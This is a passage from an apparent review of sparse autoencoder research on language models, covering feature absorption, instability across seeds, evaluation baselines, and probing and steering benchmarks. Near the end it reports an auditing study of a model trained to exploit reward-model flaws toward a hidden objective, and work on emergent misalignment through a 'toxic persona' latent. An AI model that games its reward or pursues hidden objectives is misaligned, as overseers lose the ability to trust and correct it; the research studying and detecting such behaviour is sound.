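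The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions s and w of length one, so the activation on "short" is s + w. Two separate latents rebuild it with strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single latent with the direction (s + w)/√2 rebuilds it equally well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The S latent can then stay inactive on this word without worsening the reconstruction. The lower penalty is possible because "short" never appears without "starts with S". In a toy model with four features, Chanin and colleagues found that an autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

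Every dictionary they tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. They think their measure undercounts, since it only counts cases where the main latent doesn't fire at all and a single replacement dominates. The measure covers only first letters, and it doesn't work in Gemma's last layers, where attention has already moved the spelling information to another token. But many other concepts form similar hierarchies. A latent labelled "deception" could miss the kinds of deception that have their own, more specific latents, and reading the examples on which it fires wouldn't reveal the gap.

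Matryoshka dictionaries, which Bart Bussmann and co-authors proposed in 2025 and Google DeepMind adopted for Gemma Scope 2, are the best-known attempt to fix absorption. The latents are ordered, and training requires the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that contains them, and so on up to the full dictionary. A specialised latent outside the smallest group therefore can't make up for a general latent inside it that doesn't fire. In the example, suppose the smallest group contains only the S latent. If it fires on "short" with strength 1, the group's squared error is 1, because w is missing. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the reconstruction error and reduces the penalty by only 0.59λ, so it raises the total loss unless the penalty is very strong.

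### Larger dictionaries: new units and compound units

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries are complete by moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. A latent from a larger dictionary carries new information if adding it to a smaller one improves reconstruction, and duplicates existing information if it makes reconstruction worse. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to improve reconstruction.

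Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these latents responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where it fires, the smallest dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. The smallest dictionary therefore missed some of what the larger one captured, rather than only describing it more coarsely.

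Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if they were compounds. The sparsity penalty may favour such compounds, as it could with "the in physics text". In an example from Leask and colleagues, describing a coloured shape takes two active latents if the dictionary has one for each of three colours and three shapes, but only one if it has a latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square".

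To look for such compounds, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a large dictionary, instead of on activations. It learned 2,304 parts and rebuilt each direction from four of them on average. The parts of a latent for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

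The second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance in the latents' directions, so the parts leave out much of a typical latent. It has a sparsity constraint too, so there is no more reason to consider the parts atoms than the latents. The decomposition also does not show that the model represents Einstein by combining Germany and science. The evidence better supports the conclusion that whether Einstein counts as one unit or several depends on how large a dictionary researchers train. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

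### What changes with the random seed

If there is one right answer, an autoencoder's random starting weights shouldn't affect which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by dictionary direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

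In an MLP layer of the 160-million-weight Pythia model, 42 percent of about 32,000 latents were shared between dictionaries. The figure was 30 percent for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, with 131,000 latents. Even among nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation correctly predicted when it would fire. A researcher with a single dictionary is probably missing many latents that are this easy to interpret.

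The overlap fell as dictionaries grew or used more latents per token, and rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with ReLU and a penalty on activation strength were more stable than TopK dictionaries, although the TopK ones reconstruct better. Earlier studies had found more than 90 percent agreement on GPT-2, but with smaller ReLU dictionaries.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, replied that the latents that fail to recur matter less. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, by dictionary direction alone, how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The average was about 75 percent, but most latents appeared in either nearly every run or almost none. They then removed stable latents from the reconstructions and, in a separate test, removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate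 for their firing less often. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

Explanations of the unstable latents also mentioned word fragments more often, in 39 percent of cases compared with 11 percent for the stable latents. GPT-5 could identify whether a latent was stable or unstable from its explanation alone with 88 percent accuracy.

The unstable directions differed between runs but lay in much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs divide this region in different ways, just as two sets of axes can describe the same plane. If so, the instability comes from ambiguity rather than noise. However, by their measure, the unstable directions spread over about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones, so knowing the region only modestly narrows down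 where an unstable direction could lie.

They also tried to build a more stable dictionary by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and keeping the 16,384 most likely to recur. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. The extra training moved some latents back towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

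More data also helps. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 2 dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. After only 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference level, but just 2 percent of the latents closely matched those of the reference dictionary. At 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. The paper's mathematical analysis shows that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data must eventually agree if there is a single best dictionary and training finds it, but nobody has established either condition for a language model.

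Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely report consistency across runs. With suitable choices, they reached 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on a score that averages the similarity of matched latents, where 1 means identical dictionaries. This score is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30 and 42 percent, which count latents above a threshold. Consistency also cannot prove that a latent is the model's own unit, because the penalty favours absorption in every run and a latent could recur with the same blind spot.

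### Tests with known answers

Conjecture's early successful test on artificial data had only twice as many features as dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had exactly 3,200 latents, with the number of active latents set to the correct value.

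When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, so the low scores were due to the other methods.

Real features differ greatly in how often they occur. When Korznikov and colleagues varied the frequencies to imitate this, TopK's recovery fell to 43 percent, and the other three methods recovered 7 to 9 percent. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, mostly by finding the most common features. The Matryoshka dictionary found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones. Its nested training discourages absorption but evidently doesn't solve the wider problem of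 recovery. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones, so these percentages don't apply to language models.

TopK also requires choosing how many latents are active per input, and nobody knows the right number for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and co-authors in which TopK recovered 98.4 percent of 128 artificial features with 20 active latents per input, but 23.4 percent with 50. An autoencoder allowed too many active latents can reconstruct its input from mixtures of the true features.

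The scale of the activations also affects which features an autoencoder recovers. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) trained autoencoders on two versions of the same artificial data. Each version could be converted exactly into the other, so they held the same information, but one stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others. In that version, squared error counts a mistake along the most stretched direction 10,000 times as heavily as an equal mistake along the least stretched one. The final step of a language model, which turns activations into token scores, also stretches directions unequally.

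When the true features were sparse in the unstretched version, recovery averaged 0.913 on that version and 0.506 on the stretched one, where 1 means perfect alignment. In another experiment, the features were sparse in the stretched version, and recovery was 0.84 on stretched data and 0.48 on unstretched data. Recovery was best when training used the coordinates in which the features originated, but researchers do not know which coordinates those are for a real model.

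### Trained dictionaries against random ones

On real activations, researchers have to rely on indirect scores. They can usefully test these scores by checking whether they fall when the model has learned little or nothing. Bricken and colleagues had tried this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the check to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

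Researchers trained TopK dictionaries on ordinary models, on models with random weights, and on a control in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared. A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each dictionary. In a test called fuzzing, it then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that had activated the latent.

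Fuzzing scores for trained and random models were close, especially for the largest model, while the control scored near chance. Detection, a related test in which the language model picks out whole passages that activate the latent, gave similar results. In many settings, explained variance and the similarity between activations and their reconstructions also did not clearly distinguish trained from random models.

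Trained and random models did differ in how many tokens their latents responded to. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while latents in random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Such latents are easy to explain, as in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model, and a random network preserves enough of its input for an autoencoder to find them. Heap and colleagues accept that these latents may faithfully describe what the random network does. Their result weakens the scores as evidence of learned computation, but it does not show that latents from trained models are meaningless.

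Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made the dictionary partly random. In their main comparison, each dictionary direction started at random, and its cosine similarity with that starting point had to stay at 0.8 or more during training. The table gives their main results for Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as a text's sentiment. Editing tests whether swapping latent values between, say, Paris and Tokyo changes the country the model names without changing other facts.

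| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Tests of interpretability, probing and editing showed no useful difference between the two, and explained variance differed only slightly. But a partly random dictionary can still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. This is far above the similarity of about 0.02 that is typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Training could also change the encoder, which determines when each latent fires.

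Stricter versions of the test were easier to tell apart from a trained dictionary. With the dictionary directions fixed at random values, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a fixed random encoder, these scores were 0.60 and 0.63, and only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Probing remained the weakest check. In one comparison, a dictionary with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one will often match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not judging dictionaries themselves, and suggest that any new design should clearly beat these baselines.

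### How stable an interpretability score is

An automated score also depends on the details of the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one step at a time. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between latents, for two of the paper's four scoring methods. A value near 1 means latents keep their scores relative to one another, and a value near or below zero means a latent's earlier score doesn't predict its later one. Simulation, the kind of scoring the 2023 studies used, predicts a latent's activity token by token.

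| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The Pythia model here has 160 million weights and the Apertus model has 8 billion. Under both methods, drawing a new random set of examples from the same texts nearly eliminated the differences between latents. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Some variation between collections of text is legitimate, since a latent for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, but scores also changed between two collections of general web text.

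Together, these choices in the scoring procedure accounted for more of the variation than the type of dictionary did, for every method and both models. A small reported advantage for a new dictionary may therefore reflect a difference in procedure. Averages over many latents varied less, and mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, with values between 0.02 and 0.35. Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, so some of the similarity they found could come from a weak score, although their detection results show the same pattern.

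Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers repeat the scoring with new draws before comparing dictionaries, and report the settings. Repetition makes a score more reliable, but a wrong label can still pass a test. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe how this can happen. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so a test on that sample would probably miss the error in a label that mentions only Socrates. They argue that a label should have to distinguish strong from weak activation on new text.

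They also object to giving every latent equal weight. In the dictionaries they examined, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input, and over 30 percent in some cases. The latents that contributed most were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. Most studies sample latents at random, which can make a dictionary look more readable than the latents that contribute most. Other stricter tests in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues include revising a label whenever someone finds a counterexample and checking whether it fits unrelated latents equally well.

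### Structure that is not a single direction

All of these tests rest on the assumption that the model's units are directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used groups of sparse autoencoder latents to search for units that need more than one dimension. They found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

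Engels and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circular representations to answer questions such as which day comes a certain number of days after another. They also found that position on the circle varied continuously with time. If Monday lies at angle zero and each day is a seventh of a turn further on, adding days means rotating. No single direction can represent the circle, because the direction pointing at Monday gives the same reading, cos 51° ≈ 0.62, for both Tuesday and Sunday. A dictionary can have a latent for each day, but a list of seven latents leaves out their order.

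In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) disputed the claim about continuity. They moved the activation for a weekday steadily around the circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's behaviour changed little near each day's position and quickly in between, as if in seven steps. The same movement at layer 28, near the end of the model, changed the behaviour more smoothly.

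They then looked for anything that would fall in the gaps between the days. Naming an hour of the day moved the activation by at most 6 degrees around the circle, about as far as unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" did. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering around the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but steering in another direction that tracked time of day changed it by one to two hours. Activations from ordinary web text also fell into seven clusters.

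The days of the week lie in a circle, but the model seems to treat them as seven separate states. This is somewhat more favorable to dictionaries, which can assign a latent to each state. It is still unclear how many of the other curves and loops that researchers have drawn through activations represent anything between the points.

### What the reconstruction error contains

Leask and colleagues showed that a small dictionary's reconstruction error comes partly from missing concepts, which a larger dictionary can add. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined whether missing concepts also explain the rest of the error.

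The study divided the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. If a dictionary lacks a feature with its own direction, for example, the error points along that direction whenever the feature is present, and a linear function can largely predict it. The researchers then trained new autoencoders on each part of the error from a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents. The one trained on the remainder reconstructed its data less well, and its latents were harder to interpret. The remainder's size on a given token was also harder to predict from the activation. The researchers concluded that the remainder may contain fewer features that the dictionary lacks.

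This would fit the constant error in Gao and colleagues' scaling laws. But part of that error may come from the autoencoder itself, for instance when it switches a latent on for one token and off for a nearly identical one. In that case the dictionary would not be missing anything the model uses.

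## 2025–2026: dictionary features against simpler methods

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it was hard to settle whether dictionaries find them. In early 2025, several groups turned to a more practical test. If a dictionary exposes the concepts a model works with, it should help people detect or change those concepts better than tools that are much easier to build. The simpler tools were linear probes, the difference of means behind many steering vectors, and instructions in the prompt. The results changed many researchers' minds, partly because some of the unfavorable ones came from people who had built the dictionaries.

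### Detecting concepts with a few latents

A linear probe gives a weight to every number in an activation, while a sparse probe uses only a few dictionary latents. To build a sparse probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model and the dictionary's encoder, then average each latent separately over the positive and negative examples. They keep the k latents whose two averages differ most and fit a simple classifier to them. When training examples are few or unreliable, a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in the sample. A probe limited to a handful of meaningful latents should be less likely to do so.

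Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 datasets, each posing a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and the Gemma Scope dictionaries, and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1. Besides ordinary conditions, they tried four hard ones:

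- scarce data, with as few as two training examples;
- unbalanced classes, with positive examples making up anything from 5 to 95 percent;
- wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped at random;
- shifted data, where the test text differed from the training text, for example because it was in another language.

Where the validation data were reliable, the team compared two imaginary practitioners. One used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, and the other could also choose a sparse probe. In ordinary conditions, the second practitioner chose the sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall on the test data. With scarce or unbalanced data, the extra option did not improve average performance. Wrong labels would mislead both practitioners, so for mislabelled data the team compared a sparse probe directly with an ordinary linear one, and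 again found no advantage for the sparse probe. On shifted data, the linear probe generalised better.

A single latent used to detect the phrase "living room" illustrates the last result. The team scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The latent scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it does not fire on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet did work across languages, but readers cannot tell from a label such as "mentions of living rooms" whether a latent will.

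Kantamneni and colleagues ran these tests at layer 20, where the ordinary probes did best, but some concepts may have had cleaner latents at other layers. They also concede that even a perfect list of the model's features might help a probe only slightly.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a single task of more obvious importance, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on harmful requests from a safety benchmark and harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, text added to get around a model's refusals. Other prompts looked harmful but only asked the model to count the words in a harmful sentence. The unfamiliar data consisted of 3,850 examples with different collections, jailbreaks and disguises.

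An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single latent fit even the training examples well. Probes with about 20 latents did well on the familiar data but noticeably worse on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Training linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations reduced performance by only 0.002 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The reconstructions had evidently lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar text.

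Smith and colleagues could not explain why the latents did badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, or the dictionary may lack some of the directions needed to represent it. The dictionary may also represent misleading cues as cleanly as real ones, in which case nothing would push a sparse probe toward the real ones. A usable direction did exist, but the dictionary had not isolated it. Because of this result and similar ones from other groups, the team decided to put less work into dictionaries.

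### How a weak baseline can mislead

Some classification results were more favourable. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, built classifiers from latents for safety-related tasks. These classifiers had a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) above 0.8, and beat classifiers that used the model's activations directly and others that only counted words. They also worked on toxic text in languages absent from the training examples.

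Gallifant and colleagues could combine latents from all the tokens in a text, while their activation baseline used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues measured the effect of such a difference. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the sparse probe won on 2.2 percent of datasets. When the sparse probe could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, it won on 19.6 percent of a sample of 60 datasets. That share fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary method could also draw on the whole text, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

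This probably explains part of the disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing all of it to the baseline, because the two studies also differ in their data, how they select latents and which classifier they use. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, describes the final results as substantially more negative than the earlier ones. The researchers had repeatedly found a promising advantage for latents, then seen it disappear when they looked harder for a good alternative.

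### AxBench: detection and steering on the same concepts

A probe only reads a model, but *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also compared methods for changing a model's output. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in the 2- and 9-billion-weight chat versions of Gemma 2. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent with a matching label. Methods that need examples got 144 per concept. Half of these expressed the concept, and GPT-4o-mini wrote that half.

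In the detection task, a method had to recognise new passages that expressed the concept. Some of the negative passages were deliberately difficult, using a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction, such as a request for advice, while working the concept into its answer. A language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: whether the concept was present (c), whether the answer followed the instruction (i), and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

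3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and counts as zero if any part is zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept scores nothing, and so does one that repeats the concept and ignores the instruction. For methods with an adjustable strength, the team chose the best of 14 strengths on half of the instructions and scored the other half.

The table gives averages over the layers and models tested. Fine-tuning here means training the model, or a small addition to it, on the positive examples.

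| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small edit to activations (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model only) | – | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
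| Latent that best fits the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Latents did worse than difference of means on both AxBench tasks, though the averages overstate the gap on steering. There, difference of means beat the labelled latent on 59 percent of concepts, counting ties as half. Prompting beat both by a larger margin, so AxBench is as much a negative result for simple steering vectors as for dictionaries. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, shows that a single direction can do much better when it is trained for the task.

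In the two rows for latents, choosing a latent with the labelled examples instead of by its published label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. Bad labels therefore caused much of the poor detection score, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Better detection did not improve steering. The linear probe also detected concepts well without steering well, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues on truthful answers.

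Detection on AxBench may also be easier than it sounds. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, probably because GPT-4o-mini tends to use predictable words when it writes about a concept.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

If the latents that detect a concept are often poor at producing it, researchers may have been steering with the wrong ones. Arad and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, gave each latent two scores. Both start from the tokens that the latent's direction should make more likely, which researchers can calculate by applying the model's final step directly to that direction. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text on which the latent fires, and the output score measures how well they match what the model generates when the latent is turned up.

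Latents with high output scores steered much better. Those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. A latent can therefore have a good label based on the text that activates it and still steer the model poorly. The study tested only Gemma 2 and steered with one latent at a time.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, applied this to AxBench's scoring. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts. For example, they labelled a latent "baseball" if it fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They discarded latents with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned each one's strength separately. The selected latents steered nearly as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with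 prompting somewhat unfair because the developers trained the model to follow instructions, though someone who only wants a certain output can still use a prompt.

AxBench fixed its concepts first and then tested each method on them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which the dictionary had a promising latent. Their result is therefore good evidence that dictionaries contain latents that steer well, but weaker evidence that a user will find one for a particular concept.

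Picking the highest-scoring latents may also leave out useful ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that latents with directions similar to a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well. This suggests including several latents when a dictionary has split a concept among them.

### Steering a model into another language

Language is a convenient test for steering because software can check the result. In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) translated 70 open-ended questions into 32 languages and tried to make a model answer each one in every language. Their score, again a harmonic mean, combines the share of answers in the right language with a rating of the answers' relevance and runs from 0 to 100.

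On Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary difference of means scored 84.5, while the same method applied to latents scored 42.3. Steering with neurons that respond selectively to certain languages scored 80.1, and adding a one-line instruction to the question scored 67.7.

To steer with latents, the researchers averaged the latents' strengths f over text in each language and took the difference, Δ. They added a multiple of Δ to the latents, decoded the result and put the reconstruction error e back:

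W_d(f + αΔ/‖Δ‖) + b_d + e = h + αW_dΔ/‖Δ‖

The right-hand side is the original activation h plus a fixed vector. That vector points along W_dΔ, the difference between the average reconstructions for the two languages. The dictionary method is thus an ordinary difference of means without the part that the reconstructions omit on average, so it leaves out any language information in the reconstruction error.

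However, the comparison does not isolate that cause. The ordinary vector was applied at layer 20 and the latents at layer 25, the best settings found for each, and dictionaries were available for only five layers. The strengths are not comparable either, because dividing by the length of Δ fixes the size of the change in the latents, not in the activation. The paper gives the best strength for latents as 15 in one place and 5 in another. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude from the 42-point gap that one complete procedure worked better than another, without showing that the dictionary caused the difference.

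The result for prompting depends on the model too. Llama often failed to answer in English when instructed to, and prompting scored 7.1 with English as the target. On Aya Expanse, a model made for multilingual use, prompting scored 90.2 and difference of means scored 83.1.

### Why better reconstruction did not help elsewhere

Dictionaries had improved steadily on their own terms, with lower reconstruction error for the same number of active latents. If they still lost to probes, perhaps the developers had been improving the wrong thing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained over 200 dictionaries of seven types and scored them in eight ways. One score measures how well the model still predicts text from the reconstructions. The others cover:

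- automated interpretability;
- sparse probing;
- absorption;
- editing one fact about a city without changing others;
- unlearning, which means removing dangerous biological knowledge while keeping the rest;
- spurious correlation removal, which starts with a biased probe, such as one trained on data where all doctors are men, and checks whether ablating the latents for gender removes the bias;
- targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether ablating the latents for one class, such as a profession, harms only the probe for that class.

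The dictionary types ranked differently depending on the score. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK ones but ranked first on five of the eight scores. Larger dictionaries generally reconstructed activations better and had latents that were easier to explain. But as they grew, most types showed more absorption and became worse at removing a spurious correlation.

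Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting and absorption cause this. Dividing "gender" among many specialised latents does not harm the reconstruction, but removing gender from a classifier then requires finding all of them. The larger dictionaries still did worse when the team varied the number of latents removed, so a fixed limit on that number does not explain the pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues used probing to compare eight dictionary types released between 2023 and 2024. Newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

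*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two SAEBench tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, were unreliable. Scores on both could fall as a dictionary trained, as if an untrained one were better. When the perturbation test was repeated on a single dictionary with 50 latents ablated, the scores had a standard deviation of 23 percent of their average. Chanin recommends against using either test. Matryoshka's lead on five scores included both, so it is less impressive than it first appeared, though the absorption result does not depend on them. The most reliable test in the audit was a version of sparse probing based on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, but even it was poor at distinguishing variants of one dictionary type.

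### Concepts nobody thought to label

In all of these comparisons, someone named the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this is the wrong use for a dictionary. A probe or a difference of means starts from examples of a known concept, while a dictionary can find concepts that nobody suspected. They accept that latents may be worse for acting on known concepts, but argue that this shouldn't discourage people from using them to search for unknown ones, such as hidden biases in a model or overlooked predictors of disease.

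The groups that reported the negative results had also found flaws in their datasets by using dictionaries. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have used punctuation instead of intent. They corrected the data before the main comparison, so the successful linear probes also benefited from a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a punctuation latent that could distinguish AI-written from human text, because the AI texts in that dataset usually ended with a full stop.

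They then reached the same conclusion without a dictionary by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and reading the passages that activated it most. The dictionary still has some advantage in such searches because its latents can separate cues that a probe may mix into one direction, but it is more a convenience than a necessity.

A blind audit is a harder test of discovery. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. (A reward model scores a language model's answers during training.) The researchers first taught the model about invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that the training had not rewarded. Four teams who knew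 none of this investigated the model, and three identified the objective. Their methods included feature dictionaries, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data.

The dictionary helped people find something they had not known to look for, as Peng and colleagues would expect. However, the successful teams could also read the documents describing the flaws. A follow-up study found that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to the dictionary, but an auditor who has the model without its training data cannot do this.

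The other case began with an observed but unexplained behaviour called emergent misalignment, in which models trained on a narrow kind of bad material, such as insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran a dictionary on GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, looked for latents that had become more active, and steered with them to see which ones affected the behaviour.

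The most influential latent fired on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team called it the toxic persona latent. Turning it up made the original model give malicious answers, and turning it down made the retrained model give fewer. These interventions are stronger evidence that the latent contributes to misalignment than a good label alone would be. Its activity also helped predict which retrained models would be misaligned.

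Subtracting the two models' average activations would also have given a direction, without a dictionary, but it would not have provided a collection of texts suggesting what the direction meant. Once researchers have a name for such a trait, they can write contrasting prompts and use them to find a direction with little computation, as in the persona vectors method later in 2025.

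## 2025: from features to traced computations

The toxic persona latent affects GPT-4o's answers, but this effect alone doesn't explain what activates the latent or how it leads to a malicious reply. Similarly, Templeton and colleagues found that latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers both mattered to Claude 3 Sonnet's answer about Kobe Bryant, but didn't show whether one activated the other. To explain how a model reaches an answer, researchers have to identify the latents involved and show which earlier ones activate each later one. They call such a network of causes a circuit.

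### Circuits made of dictionary latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024) looked for circuits in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and on the attention and MLP outputs of every layer, and treated each latent as a node in the model's computation. They also treated the reconstruction errors as nodes, so the latents and errors together added up to the original activations.

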